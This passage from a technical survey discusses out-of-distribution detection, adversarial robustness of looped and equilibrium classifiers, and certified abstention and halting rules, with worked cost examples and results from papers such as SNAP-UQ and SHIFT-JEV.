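Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025), in *SNAP-UQ*, measure a mismatch between expectation and activity without feeding anything back. Their method is meant for microcontrollers, the tiny chips in devices such as sensors, which often lack the memory for an ensemble. At two points in a classifier, a small added network predicts the next layer's activity from the layer before. For each unit it gives an expected value $\mu$ and a typical deviation $\sigma$. If $a_\ell$ is the actual activity of layer $\ell$, which has $d_\ell$ units, the suspicion score is

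$$S(x) = \sum_\ell \frac{w_\ell}{d_\ell} \left\| \frac{a_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell} \right\|^2,$$

where the weights $w_\ell$ add up to 1. If the prediction for a unit is 2 and its activity is 3, the unit contributes 4 when the typical deviation is 0.5, but only 0.25 when it is 2. The additional networks learn from familiar data and typically add less than 2% to the computation.

The table compares the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs with that of an ensemble and G-ODIN, which changes how the classifier is trained.

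| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs | SNAP-UQ | Ensemble | G-ODIN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Digits and clothing | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Spoken commands and other sounds | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The digit results need some caution. Lamaakal and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.07 for ordinary confidence on that pair, which would mean the network was almost always more confident about clothing than about digits. Other experiments on the same two datasets found nothing like this. In addition, the method's final score combines $S(x)$ with ordinary confidence, using weights fitted to labelled examples that include corrupted or unfamiliar inputs. The shift may therefore not have been new to the whole system, although the researchers report that $S(x)$ alone also ranked inputs well.

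SNAP-UQ is a natural comparison for detectors that track how a recurrent network's state changes from step to step. SNAP-UQ looks for unusual transitions between layers, while these detectors look for unusual transitions between time steps, which become layers when the network is unrolled. If the recurrent detectors identify unfamiliar inputs no better than SNAP-UQ does, the only possible benefit of recurrence is lower memory use.

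### Inputs built to deceive

All the shifts considered so far arise without anyone trying to defeat the detector. An attacker can make small changes to an image that cause a network to misclassify it. A second look might catch such an image if the attacker targeted only the first answer. But an attacker who knows about the second look can search for a change that makes both answers wrong in the same way. The two answers then agree, so comparing them gives no warning. The second look protects the system against such an attacker only if fooling both passes is much harder than fooling one.

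*A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* found that an ordinary equilibrium model classified 92.5% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, but none under a standard attack. The model was not protected by having its state drawn towards a fixed point, which had looked promising because it might absorb a small disturbance.

The researchers then trained models on attacked images, the usual defence. The standard attack targeted the solver's final state, so the intermediate states seemed much harder to fool. Attacks that also took the intermediate states into account removed most of this advantage. In one model, whose solver had not converged, accuracy was 80% under an attack that used the model's usual gradients, 37% when the gradients were estimated differently, and 6% under an attack that needed no gradients. The 80% result came from a poorly aimed attack, so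 it is weak evidence that the model was robust.

Under the strongest attacks, a large equilibrium model trained in this way kept 52% and 54% accuracy on two standard tests. A feedforward network of similar size scored 57% and 52%, so looping gave no consistent advantage. Averaging the intermediate states was the best defence the researchers found. They measured only whether the model gave the right label, not whether an attacker could also keep the step count or remaining error normal. Showing that re-examination detects attacks would also require testing it against attacks designed to defeat the detector.

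### The decisive experiment

An experiment to settle whether the gain comes from looking again would start with one network trained to work both with and without its loops. Training could vary the number of rounds at random and require an answer after each one. The experiment would also need two other ways of using computation and a smaller feedforward network for comparison.

| Version | Weights | Processing at the time of use |
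|---|---|---|
| Loops on | Trained with loops | Four rounds, each using the result of the last |
| Loops off | The same | One round |
| Repeats without feedback | The same | Four separate rounds on slightly altered copies of the input |
| Deep feedforward | Trained without sharing weights | One pass at the depth of four rounds |
| Small feedforward | Trained without loops | One pass at the depth of one round |

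Comparing the network with its loops on and off shows what repetition adds, including the effect of extra computation. Repeats without feedback use the same amount of computation as the loops, so any remaining advantage of the loops comes from feeding results back. Comparing the network with its loops off to the small feedforward network shows whether training with loops produced better features. Comparing the looped network to the deep feedforward network shows whether sharing weights matters beyond saving memory. All the networks should have the same training data and objective, and the deep one should also give answers at the depths that correspond to the four rounds. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* compares looped language models at matched stored size and unrolled depth, and a study of detection would benefit from the same controls.

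Each version should use the detection score that works best for it. For the looped network this might be the change between rounds, and for the others it might be energy, nearest-neighbour distance or a SNAP-UQ score. The single-pass scores should also be computed on the looped network's first round, since those scores might already capture whatever the later rounds reveal.

Researchers should choose the scores and settings using familiar data and perhaps one kind of shift, then test them once on several other kinds. These should include new classes similar to the known ones, new classes very different from them, blurred or restyled pictures of known classes, and harder instances of a known task. The OpenOOD benchmark does some of this. It tunes methods on unfamiliar classes that don't appear in the test, but for ImageNet those tuning images come from the same collection as one of the test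 sets. It also has a "full-spectrum" setting that counts degraded pictures of known classes as familiar, which makes it a good test of whether a signal detects unfamiliarity or only difficulty. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that all current methods do much worse in this setting.

A more direct way to control for difficulty is to pair each picture of a new class with a picture of a familiar class that received the same confidence in the first round. First-round confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 on these pairs by design. If the change between rounds scores higher, it contains information that first-round confidence lacks.

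Besides AUROC, the researchers should report calibration on degraded pictures of known classes, to show whether later rounds make stated confidence more accurate. They should also report selective risk at a threshold fixed beforehand, counting every answer about a picture of a new class as an error. Suppose a system answers 720 of 900 pictures of known classes and gets 36 wrong, a risk of 5%. If it also answers 40 of 100 pictures of new classes, the risk rises to 76 out of 760, or 10%.

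Several training runs are also necessary. Across three runs on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for the near group had a standard deviation of 0.002 for the nearest-neighbour score, 0.019 for ODIN and 0.024 for the Mahalanobis score. If a looped network's AUROC varied as much as the last two, a gain of 0.02 in a single run could easily be due to chance.

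## Turning the signal into safe abstention

A system that has computed a suspicion score still has to decide whether to answer, and that depends on how much a mistake costs compared with a refusal. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, trace the simplest model, in which every abstention has the same fixed cost, to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow. If a wrong answer costs $c_e$, abstaining costs $c_a$, and the answer has a probability $e$ of being wrong, then answering is cheaper when

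$$e\,c_e < c_a, \qquad \text{or} \qquad e < \frac{c_a}{c_e}.$$

If an error costs 10 and an abstention costs 1, the system should answer only when the chance of error is below 10%.

### What a second look is worth

Suppose the first pass leaves a 15% chance of error. Answering would cost 1.5 on average, so the system should abstain and pay 1. It could also take a second look, at a cost of 0.1. In 70% of such cases the second look is reassuring and the chance of error falls to 3%. In the other 30% it gives a warning and the chance of error rises to 43%. The system then answers the reassuring cases and abstains on the rest, for an expected cost of

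$$0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.61.$$

The second look reduces the loss only because it changes some decisions. If it had produced groups with error rates of 12% and 22%, the system would have abstained on both, and the loss would have been 1.1.

Now suppose the inputs shift. The system still answers after the second look in 70% of cases, but 20% of those answers are wrong. The expected loss becomes $0.1 + 0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 = 1.8$, which is worse than abstaining at once. In this example, the second look stops being worthwhile once more than about 8.6% of those answers are wrong. A network that confidently calls an okapi a horse on both passes would make this kind of error.

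### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends on how common out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are, which AUROC doesn't take into account. Suppose 1% of inputs are OOD, and a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of in-distribution inputs. Among 10,000 inputs, it flags 80 of the 100 OOD inputs and 495 of the 9,900 in-distribution ones, so only 80 of its 575 alarms, or about 14%, are correct.

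Such a detector can still be useful. If the system would get every OOD input wrong, an alarm means at least a 14% chance of error. This is above the 10% limit in the example, so the system should abstain even though most alarms are false. If only one input in a thousand is OOD, the share of correct alarms falls to 1.6%, and an alarm alone no longer justifies abstaining. A designer therefore needs to estimate how often OOD inputs will occur, which is hard to do before the system is in use.

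### From any score to a threshold

Chow's rule needs a probability of error, but a re-examination signal may be a number of loops or a distance between two answers. Labelled examples can turn such a score into a threshold without converting it to a probability. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a procedure that works for any score:

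1. Run the finished system on calibration examples kept out of training, and record each score and whether the answer was wrong.
2. List $K$ candidate thresholds, chosen before looking at the results.
3. For each threshold, count the answers it would allow and the errors among them, and compute an upper bound on the true error rate that holds with probability at least $1 - \delta/K$.
4. Use the most permissive threshold whose bound is no higher than the target $\alpha$. If none qualifies, abstain on everything.

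With probability at least $1-\delta$, the selective risk of the chosen threshold is then at most $\alpha$. The division by $K$ is necessary because searching through many thresholds is likely to turn up one that looks good by luck. The paper's pseudocode leaves out this division, so the proof does not cover a system that implements the pseudocode as written.

Even a perfect record on $k$ answers can't certify a low error rate unless $k is large enough, because a system with a true error rate of $\alpha$ would still make no errors with probability $(1-\alpha)^k$. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, calculate the required $k$ for 200 calibration examples, each of which supplies a candidate threshold, with $\delta = 0.1$. Certifying a 10% error rate takes at least 73 answers without a mistake, and certifying 5% takes 149. Hoeffding's inequality,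 a simpler but looser bound, requires 380 and 1,520, more than the calibration set contains.

A common shortcut is to choose the threshold at which the error rate on the calibration examples just meets the target. In simulations by Zhou and Wang with a 5% target, the error rate on new data exceeded the target in 49% to 73% of trials using this shortcut, even though the new data came from the same distribution as the calibration examples. The certified rules never exceeded the target in these simulations, but they cannot make up for a poor score. On recordings of machine sounds, half of them anomalous, the detectors had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.65, and the certified rules abstained on almost everything even when 20% error was allowed.

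### Why shift breaks the guarantee

The proof assumes that the calibration examples and future inputs are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their joint probability. This holds if they are all drawn independently from the same distribution, which rules out OOD inputs.

Zhou and Wang measured this effect with simulated data from six groups that differed in how common errors were and how well the score detected them. In one version, all six groups appeared in both the calibration and test data. In another, three groups supplied the calibration data and the other three the test data. The table shows the results for a 10% target with the tighter of the two bounds. With this bound, at most 10% of trials should exceed the target.

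| Calibration and test data | Trials above the target | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same groups | 0% | 64% |
| Different groups | 27% | 62% |
| Different groups, strictest threshold of any calibration group | 1% | 2% |

Coverage, the share of inputs the system answered, hardly changed when the groups changed, so an operator monitoring it would not have noticed the problem. Using the strictest threshold restored the error rate, but the system then almost never answered.

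The same paper shows how this happens with a detector of AI-generated pictures. A threshold set for a mixture of seven image generators let through almost no fakes from two of them, but fakes made up 23% to 30% of the accepted pictures for two others. The average share of fakes was acceptable only for that mixture. In tests on three held-out generators, the system exceeded its 20% target every time those were the three hardest, and never when they included at most one of the hardest three.

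Raising the confidence threshold can lower accuracy. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that a higher threshold never lowers accuracy if and only if no band of confidence is more accurate than everything above it. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time when its confidence is between 0.6 and 0.8, but only 70% of the time above 0.8. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 then removes the better answers. In a film recommendation test that split the data by time, Doku used the number of past ratings as the confidence score. As the threshold rose, accuracy dropped at as many points as it did with random abstention, because old ratings are a poor guide to tastes that have changed. Using ensemble disagreement and the recency of ratings reduced these drops but did not eliminate them.

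Rabanser and Papernot found a similar loss of ranking quality on simulated data and on cancer images from a hospital that was not in the training data. As the shift grew, abstention became worse at filtering out the hard inputs. To avoid this, a re-examination signal would have to keep its ranking quality under shift, which calibration on familiar data cannot test.

### Correcting for a known shift

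If the new conditions are known, the calibration examples can be weighted to resemble them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 calibration pictures show night scenes, but half the pictures the system sees in use will. Each night picture then gets a weight of 50, and each daytime picture about 0.5. The estimated error rate now depends heavily on the ten night pictures, and an error on one of them raises it by 5 percentage points. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) concludes more generally that large weights may require larger calibration samples, while capping the weights usually biases the estimate.

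Weighting needs inputs from the new conditions, but not their correct labels. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) tests a method of this kind on photographs from wildlife cameras. The classifier returned a set of labels that was supposed to contain the right one 90% of the time. Distribution shift lowered that share by roughly 10%. On average, one version of the weighting recovered more than 7% and another almost 10%.

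Reweighting the calibration data assumes that an input has the same correct label wherever it appears and that the calibration data contain at least some inputs similar to the new ones. If the data contain only pictures of cats and dogs, for example, no weighting can make them represent pictures of airplanes.

### Guarantees for stopping early

The same mathematics can set a halting rule. Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, studied networks that can answer from an intermediate layer once their confidence passes a threshold $\lambda$. Given $n$ calibration examples and a loss of at most $B$, they choose the lowest threshold for which

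$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \leq \epsilon,$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the average loss on the examples. This keeps the expected loss on new inputs below $\epsilon$. One of their losses is 1 when the early answer differs from the full network's answer and 0 otherwise. With 99 examples and a target of 5%, the two answers may differ on at most four examples.

That loss needs no labels, because it compares the network only with itself. If the early exit and the full network both classify an okapi as a horse, the loss is zero. The guarantee therefore limits the harm from stopping early, not the total error rate. It also assumes that later answers are better on average, which is false for the looped transformers that lost accuracy when they ran for too long.

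*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) sets two thresholds for reasoning models. A model stops and answers when its confidence is high enough, and it gives up when its confidence fails to rise on schedule. The second condition is closer to a warning signal because, unlike a rule that stops when the answer is stable, it separates questions the model has solved from those it will probably never solve.

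The upper threshold controls the share of all questions on which the model stops confidently and is wrong. This is weaker than limiting selective risk, the share of answered questions that the model gets wrong. If the limit is 5% and the model stops confidently on only 20% of questions, a quarter of those answers could be wrong. To limit selective risk, an operator has to divide this error by the share of questions answered, as Dong and Shinnou do.

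A certified stopping rule should also beat a simple alternative, such as a fixed token budget. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) compares each rule with a fixed budget that has passed the same certification, and includes the tokens used for provisional answers in the rule's total. Without such a comparison, a monitor could appear efficient even if its checks used as many tokens as stopping early saved.

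### SHIFT-JEV

*SHIFT-JEV*, released in October 2026, is the most direct test in this report of certified abstention on kinds of shift that were absent from the calibration data. It uses language models to choose from a list of options, such as possible purposes of a customer's message. A small added model predicts errors from the spread of the probabilities, the margin between the top two options, the number of options, and the probability the language model gives to anything outside the list. For the smaller language model, the system also reorders the options, asks again and compares the answers. The model does not see its first answer, so this is re-examination without feedback.

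The researchers calibrated the system on four familiar tasks and two others that served as examples of shift. They then tested it on nine shifted datasets with three training runs each, giving 27 tests. The table shows the results for a target error rate of 10%, with coverage and error rates averaged over the shifted datasets.

| Model and abstention rule | Coverage | Errors among answers | Tests above target |
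|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-0.6B, highest probability | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, learned uncertainty score | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, full system | 33.3% | 5.2% | 4 |
| Qwen3-4B, highest probability | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B, learned uncertainty score | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 |
| Qwen3-4B, full system | 60.1% | 6.2% | 6 |

The learned score was safer than ordinary confidence, probably because a given probability means something different with 77 options than with two. The extra parts of the full system added little. Removing the reordering check, which doubled the computation needed for scoring, raised the number of tests above target only from 4 to 5. Applying the stricter of two certified thresholds, one from the familiar tasks and one from the example shifts, to every input worked best. It left 3 and 2 tests above target, but the researchers found this rule only after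 seeing the results.

With a target of 5%, the full system had no tests above target because it answered almost nothing. Its coverage of shifted inputs was 0% with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger.

No threshold could have worked well for the smaller model on two of the datasets, because even the 5% of answers in which it was most confident were wrong 30% to 60% of the time. One dataset contained banking requests with 77 possible purposes, and the other contained financial news posts on 20 topics.

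The test that most resembled meeting a new class removed the correct option from the list, so every possible answer was wrong. The full system abstained on only about 40% of these questions with either model. With the larger model, the share ranged from 14% to 72% across training runs.

An input's distance from familiar ones predicted errors about as well as guessing, with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger. Some unfamiliar inputs were easy, and the models gave confident wrong answers to some questions that looked familiar. A detector can therefore identify OOD inputs well without being a reliable guide to when a system should abstain.

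Distance was much better at detecting a change in the whole stream of inputs. When all inputs started coming from a new subject area, an alarm based on accumulated distance went off in 97% to 98% of simulated streams, after about 12 inputs. The alarm missed changes in how common each answer was, but a count of the model's recent answers detected those in 95% to 99% of streams. Switching to a stricter threshold after an alarm helped only partly. On a broad set of exam questions, it reduced the share of streams above the 10% target from 98% to 44% for the smaller model and from 100% to 84% for the larger one.

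### Learning from feedback in use

A system can also adjust its threshold while it runs, but it needs to find out which answers were wrong. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) points out that the best threshold for early exits depends on the input distribution, and that adapting it to drift requires knowing the risk. Methods differ mainly in how they get this information.

The most expensive approach is to label new examples from each task. *SHIFT-JEV* retrains on 300 of these examples and uses another 160 to certify a new threshold. This restored useful coverage on one task with previously unseen kinds of request, where the smaller model answered 44.5% of inputs with a 4.5% error rate. On the financial posts, it answered only 1.2% of inputs, and 40% of those answers were wrong. The batch was evidently too small to certify the threshold reliably.

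*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents a method for deciding when to abstain that needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer. The method keeps a weight for each of 1,000 possible confidence thresholds, picks one at random according to the weights, and lowers the weights of thresholds that do badly. One piece of feedback can update the weights of many thresholds. If the system answers with a confidence of 0.8, every threshold up to 0.8 would have allowed the same answer, so a thumbs-down counts against all of them. When the system abstains, it doesn't learn whether its answer would have been right.

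The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses questions based on the system's past behaviour, but it takes effect slowly. After 30,000 questions, the formula still allows the number of errors to exceed the target by about 7.5% of all questions, at 95% confidence. The method did better in simulated conversations. With a target of 10%, the error rate fell to about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with 19% when the system answered everything.

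But the guarantee covers the whole stream, not each kind of input. Lee and colleagues mixed two sets of trivia questions, again with a target of 10%. Whatever the mixture, the error rate was 5–7% on the easier set and 16–21% on the harder one. If only 1% of inputs are OOD, a system could get all of them wrong and add only one percentage point to its overall error rate. An online threshold could therefore meet its target indefinitely without the system ever refusing an OOD input.

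The feedback may also be unreliable. In these experiments, a language model judged the answers and agreed with human labels on about 92% of a sample. A zoo visitor who asks an app to name an animal may give the wrong answer "horse" a thumbs-up because they don't know what the animal is.

### What no detector can learn

Detection has theoretical limits because unfamiliar inputs can come from any distribution other than the training distribution. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) prove that detection is impossible under certain conditions, though they note that some of those conditions may not hold in practice.

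Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider a learner that sees only familiar examples and must then separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. They prove that this can be impossible even when the two kinds never overlap, however many examples the learner sees. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and an input that falls in a gap could be of either kind, because both possibilities fit the data equally well.

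Assumptions about the shift can make the problem solvable. If every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance $\tau$ from every familiar one, the learner can accept inputs within $\tau$ of a training example and reject the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it will wrongly reject very few familiar ones. If the familiar inputs also fit inside a region of known size, the learner can calculate in advance how many examples it needs. Garov and Chaudhuri prove a similar result for distributions whose density changes smoothly.

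This helps explain why nearest-neighbour detectors often work but sometimes fail. In the experiment where a network's features for dogs overlapped with those for cats, no gap $\tau$ existed between familiar and unfamiliar features. The impossibility proof covers every algorithm, including ones that loop. A second look can help if it brings a favourable assumption closer to being true, for example by separating features that the first pass merged.

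Abstention can be easier than detection, because a system can safely answer an unfamiliar input if it knows the answer. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies a stream of familiar inputs into which an adversary inserts any number of others. Mistakes count against the learner on any input, but abstentions count only on familiar ones. The learner keeps every rule that fits the labels so far and calculates how much uncertainty would remain under each possible label for the new input. It abstains if a lot of uncertainty would remain under both labels. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more, so that a mistake removes much of the uncertainty.

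The result depends strongly on whether the learner knows the distribution of familiar inputs. In the simplest case, the rule gives one label below some cutoff and another above it. Over a million inputs, a learner that knows the distribution makes at most 48 mistakes and, on average, no more than two needless abstentions. A learner that doesn't know it faces a trade-off. Ignoring constant factors, it can make about 1,000 of each, or about 32 mistakes and 32,000 needless abstentions. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no method can substantially improve on this trade-off for the hardest problems of this kind, even if the adversary fixes the inserted inputs in advance.

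These bounds grow with the complexity of the set of rules, so they give no useful limit for a large neural network. They also assume that one of the learner's rules gives the correct label for every input, including the inserted ones. This assumption can hold for a dog in fog, but not for an airplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs.

### Fallbacks when time is short

Chow's rule assigns a known penalty to abstention, but that penalty depends on what happens after the system abstains. It is low in an example from Blanchard and colleagues, where a processor can either guess which way a program will branch and start work early, or wait for the answer and lose only a little time. Yu and Blanchard mention a conservative default policy for content moderation, and human review for medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. These fallbacks take longer, and a car cannot always wait for a person.

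Suppose a driving system's error carries a loss of 10, while stopping carries a loss of 1 on an empty side street and 4 in a fast lane. By Chow's rule, the system should stop on the side street when the chance of error exceeds 10%, but in the fast lane only when it exceeds 40%. The right action for a given suspicion score can therefore depend on where the car is. Looking again also takes time, and at 30 metres per second the car travels 15 metres during half a second of extra processing. It would often do better to begin an action it can reverse, such as slowing down, and look again while it does so.

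Passing the case to a stronger model is fast, but both models may fail on the same inputs. *SHIFT-JEV* cites a comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch in which small decision models and larger language models made mistakes on the same items. If so, agreement between the two models is poor evidence that an unfamiliar input is safe to answer.

Human reviewers can handle only a limited number of inputs, and a distribution shift tends to overload them suddenly. The detector in the example above sends them 575 of every 10,000 inputs, and most of those 575 are false alarms. If the whole stream changes and the system abstains on everything, as it did on banking requests in the simulated *SHIFT-JEV* streams, the reviewers get all 10,000. A fallback designed for the normal abstention rate could fail during a large shift, so its designers should test it at the abstention rate such a shift would produce.
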